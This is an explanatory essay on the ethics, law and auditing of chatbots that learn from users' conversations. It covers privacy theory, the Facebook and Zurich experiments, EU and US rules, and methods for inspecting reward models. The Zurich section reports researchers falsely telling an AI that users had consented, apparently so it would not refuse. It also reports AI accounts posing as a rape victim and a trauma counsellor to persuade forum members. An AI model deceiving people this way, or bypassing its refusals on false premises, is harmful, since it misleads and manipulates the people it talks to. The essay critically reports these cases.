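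Using the data sometimes benefits users. For example, a chatbot that learns from complaints about wrong answers will help people like those who complained. There is also a precedent in medicine, where ethics committees sometimes allow research on patients' records without consent when the risk is low and asking everyone would be impractical. But a chatbot company usually decides for itself whether the benefit is worth it, and it may mistake users' approval for benefit, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Targeted persuasion mostly benefits the landlords' association rather than users, though users may benefit too if the association is right about rents.

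The argument for using the data without asking is therefore fairly strong when the data is used to improve answers, provided that people can easily opt out. It is weaker when the data is used to estimate public opinion, though publishing the results would strengthen it, and it fails when the data is used for targeted persuasion.

### A secret told to a companion

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* offers another way to judge these uses. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who tells a doctor about a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or for a fee. A new practice that breaks these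 norms is presumed wrong unless its defenders can show that it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, better than the old one.

Suppose Marta tells a companion chatbot that she hasn't voted since her father's eviction, and that even her sister doesn't know why. The company that runs the chatbot uses software that labels her a disillusioned voter, and later sells a political party an estimate of how many such people live in each region.

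Marta told a family secret in confidence, and the company turned it into political information and sold it, which clearly breaches the norms of friendship. The sale doesn't improve companionship either, and users who knew about it would probably confide less.

The company's best reply is that Nell is software, so Marta was always writing to a company, and that the party received only a number. The theory is hard to apply here because companion chatbots are too new to have settled norms. They resemble a friend, a diary and a commercial service, which all have different rules. But a company that designs a character to seem like a friend, and profits when people treat it as one, can't easily claim that only the norms of a commercial service apply. Its point about the number is stronger. Sharing a regional total is a much smaller breach than sharing a list of names, although the company still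 used what Marta said in confidence for a purpose she would not have expected.

The theory also explains why people can object to the use of public information. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a 2024 paper based on posts from a Reddit forum about schizophrenia. The researchers had anonymised the posts, but members objected to the lack of consent and worried that readers might identify them. The journal later retracted the paper.

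Survey evidence for Nissenbaum's theory is mixed. The theory holds that the recipient and the purpose should usually matter, but neither made a detectable difference in Tran and colleagues' scenarios about sharing chats. That result may not apply to secrets people tell a companion chatbot, which are very different from a short scenario about a hospital.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In June 2014, the journal PNAS published an experiment by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers affiliated with Cornell University. For a week in January 2012, they changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. For some users, software left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out a share of those with negative words. For control groups, it left out posts at random.

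People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. When the software removed negative posts, the opposite happened. Those who posted wrote an average of about 200 words each that week, so the drop in positive words was roughly one word for every five people. The effect could still have been larger for a few vulnerable users, and the study measured only what people wrote, not how they felt.

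The paper said that accepting Facebook's data policy was informed consent to the research. However, Facebook did not add "research" to the uses listed in that policy until four months after the experiment began, according to *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014). Facebook replied that the policy gave consent whether or not it used the word "research".

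Cornell's ethics board decided that the project didn't fall under its rules because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. According to Retraction Watch, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told The Atlantic that the researchers had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset". But the paper says all three authors designed the research. If so, Cornell treated the experiment as entirely Facebook's even though its own researchers had helped design it.

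After an outcry, PNAS's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal had still considered it appropriate to publish the paper. In October, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, conceded in *Research at Facebook* (2014) that the company should have considered other ways to study the question and had more senior people review the plan. He announced extra review for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions, an internal review panel and staff training, but no plan to ask users for consent.

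### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

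The researchers also had an AI guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, to make the arguments more persuasive. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they falsely told the AI in its instructions that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers may have included this claim to stop the AI from refusing.

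According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The first point is the strongest, since the forum's members had at least invited persuasion. But they hadn't agreed to let anyone profile them, and a member moved by the story of an invented rape survivor was relying on false evidence.

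The researchers reported that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's views. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for other bots, trolls and deleted posts, so the study's scientific value is also in doubt.

Unlike Cornell's board, the Zurich faculty's ethics committee assessed the plan, as part of a larger project on reducing political polarisation, according to Ho (2025). It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to Pursuit, the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but switched to personalised ones without seeking approval for the change.

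The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers then decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand.

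Facebook's experiment affected far more people than the Zurich experiment, but it only changed which of their friends' real posts they saw. The Zurich researchers lied to people about who was speaking. They also had at least a partial alternative, since OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum without experimenting on its members.

### When researchers may deceive people

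Research ethics allows some deception. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) permits it if the study is valuable enough and no workable alternative exists. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as soon as they feasibly can, which is called *debriefing*, and let people withdraw their data. Debriefing can't make an unwilling participant willing, but it can correct false beliefs and give people back some control over their data.

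Under the Common Rule, researchers can sometimes avoid full review for brief, harmless studies, such as having people play an online game. According to Oregon State University, if such a study involves deception, participants have to agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them or leave them unaware of the study's purpose. People can therefore consent to a study without knowing everything about it. Zhan and colleagues deceived participants in their trial of chatbots that secretly collected personal data, then debriefed them.

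The bioethicist Samia Hurst applies similar conditions to the Reddit experiment in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Before waiving consent, she would ask whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge was worth it. She would also require debriefing and permission from the moderators, just as researchers need a school's permission before studying its pupils. The AI posed as a trauma therapist, which probably made the study too risky for a waiver, though Hurst admits she might not have foreseen it.

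The researchers did not debrief people in this way in either experiment. Facebook's users learned about the experiment on them from a journal article and the news coverage two years later, while the forum's members heard from their moderators. A chatbot company could easily debrief its users by sending them a message.

### Why product tests usually escape these rules

The Common Rule covers research meant to produce *generalisable knowledge*, meaning findings that apply beyond the case studied. A company that compares two versions of a product usually just wants to know which one works better. A private company that pays for its own research usually doesn't have to follow the Common Rule anyway. As KevinMD (2014) points out, Google once tested 41 shades of blue to see which got more ad clicks, and nobody treats such tests as research under the rule. Facebook was criticised largely because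 it published its results, so the rules give companies a reason to keep their experiments private.

Universities can then study the results. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* describes an archive of headline tests that the media company Upworthy ran on its readers. Cornell's ethics board decided that research ethics rules didn't cover the archive because it held no information about individuals, and Upworthy had run the tests years earlier without academic help. That reasoning is more convincing here than in the Facebook case, where the academics had helped design the experiment.

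There is a good argument for running product tests without asking users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the "A/B illusion", in which people object to an experiment comparing two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone. If a company may give all its users a more cheerful chatbot, it seems odd to forbid it from giving that version to half of them and measuring the effect.

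This defence works only if both versions are acceptable. It doesn't excuse a bot that pretends to be a rape survivor, which would be wrong even if every user got the same bot. Meta's test of hearts is a harder case, because the versions trained to get more hearts also broke safety rules slightly more often in tests.

### Settled European law

If Marta lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any chat data that can identify her. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses the data for. Consent is one basis, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Pressing "Accept" on terms that mention profiling in paragraph nine doesn't meet this standard.

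The company may not need consent, though. It can rely on *legitimate interest* if its interest is real, lawful and clearly stated, it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to pursue that interest, and users' interests and rights don't outweigh it. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to help users can count as a legitimate interest. A company relying on this basis must respect users' right to object.

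Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, a company has to specify its purposes when it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible one. The GDPR treats producing statistics as a compatible purpose if proper safeguards are in place, but the results have to be aggregate figures, and nobody may use them to support decisions about particular people. This could help a company justify using the data to estimate public opinion, but not to list people to persuade.

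Sensitive data, such as data about political opinions, religious beliefs and health, have extra protection. Legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using them, so companies often need explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. A label such as "probably votes for the left" is therefore sensitive even if it's wrong.

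Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required explicit consent to use personal data for targeting online political advertising. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data for this purpose.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this leads them to make choices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed some of its rules, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm COBALT confirm that it didn't postpone the duty to disclose.

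| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new bans added by the amendment | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those meant to influence how people vote | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The rules on voting don't cover tools that only help organise a campaign and whose output voters never see directly. A party's private estimate of how many disillusioned voters live in each region might well fall outside these rules.

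### What remains in dispute in Europe

It isn't settled how far "improving the product" can justify using people's chats without consent. In the 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice didn't rule this out, but it doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, given how much data Meta used and what users could reasonably expect. The EDPB took a more permissive view in an opinion that guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. It suggested a company can strengthen its case by offering an unconditional opt-out from the start and waiting before it trains on new data, so that people have time to use their rights.

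The definition of sensitive data is also unclear in borderline cases. If a remark about a landlord counts as revealing a political opinion, nearly every long chat history will contain sensitive data. If it counts only once a company has inferred someone's politics from it, companies can store and train on many more conversations without explicit consent.

A company that broke the law by training a model on Marta's chats could still use that model lawfully. According to the EDPB, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the lawfulness of using the model if the company can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data. The EDPB says regulators have to decide case by case whether a model still contains personal data.

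The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers harm to groups as well as individuals, but it isn't clear whether shifting millions of people's opinions by one point would count as significant harm.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make explicit that companies can rely on legitimate interest when developing AI. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

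### Companion chatbots in the United States

The California Legislature's companion chatbot law, *CA SB243*, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, if a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must repeat that it is an AI and suggest a break at least every three hours. Companies must start reporting annually to the state in July 2027, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

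Colorado, Utah and Maine also require disclosure in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These rules help Marta know she is talking to a machine, but not what the company infers from what she says. California's general privacy law does treat inferences about a person's preferences and attitudes as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they use and share what people tell the chatbots. The order did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The commission can also act against deceptive business practices, which might include a companion chatbot promising to keep a secret when staff can read the chat. A company might argue that it had not instructed the model to make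 the promise, but it is unclear whether that would be a good defence.

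## How users and outsiders can check the values learned from chats

Legal rights over inferences help Marta only if she can find out what a company has inferred. Outsiders who want to know which values a chatbot has learned from people like her cannot look them up, because a model that has learned from millions of small reactions contains no list of values.

### What users can see and change

A company could offer users five kinds of control over the record of their values. The table shows what each would do for Marta.

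| Control | What it gives her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory page | Notes the chatbot keeps for later chats, such as "works shifts" | Inferences it makes afresh from old chats, and labels stored elsewhere |
| Editable profile | A chance to correct "dislikes the police" | Uses the company has already made of the label, and whether it will infer it again |
| Explanation with evidence | The messages behind a label | Anything else that influenced the model, such as a stereotype |
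| Opt-out from training | Keeps her future chats out of training | Earlier chats, and inferences made for other purposes |
| Deletion | Removes the stored chat | Models that have already trained on it |

Users can easily mistake a memory page for a complete record. A chatbot with access to Marta's old chats can work out that she sides with tenants whenever the subject comes up, without storing a note about it. Other parts of the company may keep labels too, such as OpenAI's list of topics for choosing ads. Marta couldn't fill these gaps by asking the chatbot what it knows about her, because it would write a plausible description on the spot and probably couldn't see what other systems had stored.

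Users can dispute a label much more easily when they can see the evidence for it. If Marta sees that "dislikes the police" is based on one request for a film, she can explain that she hears enough about police work at home. But seeing the evidence can also persuade people to abandon a correct answer, as may have happened to the man in the Day study who gave up his own rating after reading the model's reasons.

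An opt-out tells her nothing about what the company has already inferred. It can also have exceptions, such as OpenAI's rule about rated replies.

### Why deletion doesn't reach a trained model

When a company trains a model on Marta's chat, it slightly adjusts a huge number of the numerical settings inside the model, and later examples adjust the same ones again. No separate part of the model holds her chat. The surest way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which would be far too expensive for each removal request.

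Retraining would also change very little. Meta's heart model learned from a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Without Marta's heart, the share would fall from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent, and the new model would almost certainly reward the same things. (An exception is unusual text that a model has memorised word for word, where one person's chat can matter.)

Deleting a chat is still worthwhile, especially before training starts, because it keeps the chat away from staff, hackers and future models. But no single user can change what a model has learned from everyone, whatever controls the company offers.

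### Trying to fool the chatbot

A user who can't see or correct a profile might try to make it inaccurate. In *How to Trick AI* (2020), Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues tested whether people could do this. They asked 21 people, aged 20 to 28, to chat with a customer service chatbot about a smartphone problem, a holiday and a backpack. The chatbot, from Juji, which also made the survey chatbot that interviewed gamers, scored the Big Five personality traits from how people wrote.

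After seeing their profiles, participants went through the same scenarios again and tried to make their new profiles as different as possible from the first. The most successful would win €50. Participants thought of 41 strategies, such as using swear words, pretending to be someone else and saying the opposite of what they meant. The most popular strategy was to change how much they wrote.

Each trait score changed by an average of 7.6 to 9.5 points out of 100. The study had no control group of people who chatted twice without trying to fool the chatbot, so some of the change may be ordinary variation.

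Participants also probably had little to disguise. The chatbot gave everyone high scores for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism and low scores for openness and conscientiousness, and its scores did not correlate significantly with those from a standard questionnaire. One reason may be that people wrote only 717 words on average in the first round, and the chatbot needed about 1,000.

Even so, some participants trusted the profile over their own view of themselves. Others didn't want to edit it because they suspected they were biased, and one said that "people don't assess themselves correctly". Marta may therefore leave a wrong label in an editable profile because she assumes the software is more accurate than she is.

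Ten of the 21 said that fooling a chatbot would be too exhausting in everyday life. Fooling one is probably harder now, because a language model can understand people even if they change their spelling or write less. Marta could still lie, but if she lies about her deposit, she will get bad advice about it.

### What makes a reward model hard to inspect

A company that trains on users' reactions stores what it has learned about them mainly in the reward model. An auditor who inspected this model would find very many numbers, none of them labelled as a value such as fairness.

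The training data would help, but they are private conversations that the company can't publish without exposing its users. The company may also know little about the contributors. It can tell which account a heart reaction came from, but usually not whether the person is a tenant or a landlord. If it has detached chats from accounts, it can't identify the account either.

Giving auditors access to the data would also leave it unclear whether users chose answers for the values they expressed. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines why people preferred one answer to another, including in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of the feedback explicitly gave agreement with the person's values as a reason. Most people cited general qualities such as helpfulness, and they didn't cite values steadily more often as the two answers' values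 grew further apart. People may leave some reasons unstated, but an auditor who found that users had mostly chosen pro-tenant answers couldn't conclude that they chose them for being pro-tenant.

### Scoring answers that differ in one value

Auditors can learn a lot without seeing the data if the company lets them submit text and read the scores. For example, they could write a request for advice about a landlord who wants to keep part of a deposit because of a stain. They would then write two answers with the same facts, one giving more weight to the tenant's hardship and the other to the landlord's loss.

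If the tenant's answer scores 1.2 higher, the standard formula predicts that people would prefer it 77 per cent of the time. But the answer might also be warmer or have neater formatting. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a check for this, which rewrites the preferred answer to remove such features while keeping its content, and then measures how far the gap moves:

change = | original gap − gap after rewriting |

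If the gap falls from 1.2 to 0.3, style accounted for three quarters of it, and the predicted preference drops to 57 per cent. If the gap falls below zero, the reward model scores the other answer higher, so the auditors shouldn't treat the original result as evidence of a value.

Auditors can't tell from one pair of answers about a deposit whether a model has learned fairness or sympathy for tenants. They would also need pairs about wills, wages and queues, and some in which a tenant cheats a landlord. If the model favoured the fairer answer in nearly all of them, fairness would be a reasonable explanation.

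They also have to guess which values to test, so they may miss some. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids this by starting from answers that a reward model has already scored. It proposes concrete features that might explain why some answers scored higher, then adds each feature to one answer and removes it from another. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

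A reward model may also behave differently when it has information about the user. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gives reward models a person's value profile and tests whether they pick the answer that fits it, for example when the person asks whether to believe in God. If a company's reward model is given users' profiles, auditors would need to repeat their tests with many invented profiles. Otherwise they could miss a model that treats most people well and a few badly, like the chatbot that learned to recognise susceptible users.

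### Values that didn't come from users

A reward model can favour a value that did not come from its users. Companies usually build one from an existing language model, which already has tendencies from its training text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

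Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "capability", and *communion*, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. In one case, the same developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same human preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

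On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Llama-based models included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), so these models don't necessarily rank freedom above love in general.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but never closed. Closing most of it seemed to take more than about 100,000 preferences, and even that didn't close the gap with models built on Qwen, a third family. These models were small, and one-word answers are very different from advice about a deposit. Still, an auditor who finds that a company's reward model scores freedom highly can't assume that the company's users value freedom as much.

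The company could resolve much of this doubt by training two reward models that differ only in whether they learn from users' chats. If both models' scores favour the tenant by 0.3, the chats didn't cause the preference, but if the gap rises to 1.1 only in the model that learns from chats, the chats probably caused it.

In an earlier audit, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models favour. Seven open models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into shares:

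share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, tended to be similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education.

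Part of this surprising result may come from the method. Halving all of a model's scores keeps the answers in the same order but changes the shares to 51, 31 and 19 per cent. A model whose scores are close together will therefore resemble any group whose members are divided, whatever they are divided about. A good match also doesn't show that the group supplied the training data. Testing a reward model can show which opinions it scores highly, but auditors need the company's records to find out whose judgements it was trained on.

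### Correcting the logs with a survey

Auditors can also check a company's claims about its users by asking some of them. Suppose a company uses a classifier to predict from chat logs whether each of a million users approves of rent control, and it classes 62 per cent as approving. The company then puts the question to 1,000 of the million users, chosen at random, and all of them answer. The classifier had classed 60 per cent of this group as approving, but only 51 per cent say they do.

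Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the three figures:

corrected estimate = average prediction for all users + average of (true answer − prediction) for the users who were asked

Here, that gives 62 + (51 − 60) = 53 per cent. The classifier was nine points too high for the people who answered, so the company takes nine points off its figure for everyone.

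The classifier's estimate of support is two points lower for the 1,000 surveyed users than for all users, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few supporters. Adding those two points to the survey's 51 per cent also gives 53 per cent.

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = √(variance of (true answer − prediction) / number asked + variance of predictions / number in the logs)

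The result depends on how often the classifier is wrong about individuals. If it wrongly counts 12 per cent of users as supporters and misses 3 per cent who are supporters, the first variance is 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09², or about 0.142. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, to which the million logs add almost nothing.

The survey alone would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95 per cent margin therefore shrinks from about ±3.1 points to ±2.3, the same improvement as surveying roughly 760 more people.

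With a poor classifier, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the survey alone. If the classifier misclassified 30 per cent of users and were still nine points too high overall, the standard error would be 1.7 points, slightly more than the survey's. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the survey. For this classifier the best weight is about 0.41, which gives an estimate of 51.8 per cent with a standard error of 1.4 points.

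The method treats people's survey answers as the truth, so it can't correct for respondents who say what sounds good. The company also can't reuse the same 1,000 answers to build the classifier, because that would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The correction applies only to the average, so if the classifier has wrongly listed Marta as a supporter of rent control, she stays on the list.

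### What happens when people don't answer

Real surveys rarely get an answer from everyone. Suppose the company had to invite 2,000 random users to get its 1,000 answers. The classifier still makes a prediction for the 1,000 who didn't reply, but nobody knows what they think. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Classifier says | Really approve | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who answered | 60% | 51% | 9 points too high |
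| 1,000 who didn't, first case | 64% | 55% | 9 points too high |
| 1,000 who didn't, second case | 64% | 61% | 3 points too high |

In the first case, 53 per cent of all 2,000 people approve, so the corrected estimate is right even though those who answered hold different opinions from those who didn't. The survey alone would have been two points too low.

In the second case, 56 per cent approve, but the method still gives 53. The classifier overestimates approval by less among people who didn't answer the survey, so subtracting nine points for everyone is too much. This could easily happen if people who avoid surveys also write about politics differently. Even with 100,000 answers of the same kind, the standard error would be about 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be three points too low.

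The company can't use its logs to tell the two cases apart. It could follow up with a random selection of those who didn't reply, offer them more money and check whether the classifier's error differs for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some situations where the two groups differ, but the company has to know or assume something about how they differ. Even a perfect correction would describe only the chatbot's users, not the public.

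### How Anthropic can link interviews to usage

To make such a correction, a company has to connect what people say with what it infers from their chats. The 2026 terms for Anthropic Interviewer allow something close to this, as the company can combine interview answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Anthropic says automated tools group related responses. If someone takes part in more than one study, the company may analyse their answers together to see how their views change.

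Aggregated data would be enough for the corrected estimate, which needs only three averages. The standard error is harder to calculate because it depends on how often the classifier is wrong about individuals, which averages don't show. The terms allow Anthropic to compare the two kinds of data but don't commit it to correcting its published figures this way. The people it interviewed in December 2025 volunteered by responding to a pop-up. If later participants volunteer the same way, they may differ from other users as in the second case.

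Someone who agrees to talk about their hopes for AI may not expect Anthropic to compare their answers with what they do in other chats. It would help if people could see the summary of their use before agreeing to the comparison.

Anthropic says it may share interview data with selected researchers or journalists, depending on the choices participants make during the session. Researchers could then check how Anthropic interpreted the interviews, but they would also need usage data to check what it inferred from chats.

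### Asking people which values a model should follow

A company can openly ask people how a chatbot should behave instead of inferring their values from chats. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later one. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could represent people in discussions of AI policy.

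| | Participants | What they did | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Proposed rules and voted on them | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons | OpenAI changed its written rules |
| Anthis and colleagues | 746 people | Divided a budget for AI safety, in person or through an agent | None |

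Anthropic's experiment remains unusual because the researchers trained a model on the public's rules and compared it with a near-identical one. Participants wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable proposals. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted.

The researchers chose the rules by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that did. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 99 and 60 per cent support scored 0.59. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also drops most subjects on which the groups disagree. If tenants and landlords had voted on rent control, the final list would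 probably have left it out.

About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at maths and language. But both models reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, and changing the rules didn't measurably alter that. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its rules. They had also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

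OpenAI asked people to rank example answers instead of asking them about rules. It then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guide to how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. But the model had already trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people without the guide. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

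OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes, which it then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but not proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for refusing tailored political content, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about mass persuasion. But it didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted. It also published no comparison of models trained with and without the changes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in this kind of public input.

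Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tried to reduce the time it takes to participate. An AI agent interviewed each person and then argued for their priorities in a discussion with other agents. Each person also tried two alternatives. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents. In the other, they gave their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone.

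Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they preferred having an agent to relying on the single AI. Agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

People's sense of fairness may not be a reliable guide here. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. If Marta wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent between four purposes and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the match would be 80 out of 100. Agents got closer matches when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The model behind the agent also mattered, with Claude Opus 5 having the most influence and Mistral Large the least. So people with the same opinions could have unequal influence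 because they used different agents.

An agent that interviews Marta can at least show her what it plans to argue. If a company built the agent from her chat history instead, the agent might campaign for tenants because of one remark about a film.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the choices of anonymous crowdworkers. A constitution is also easier to understand and debate than users' hearts. But being able to read the rules doesn't give people a say in them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic has the final authority under Claude's constitution, and that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. OpenAI also kept the final decision, but it published its participants' responses, so outsiders can compare what people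 asked for with what the company did.
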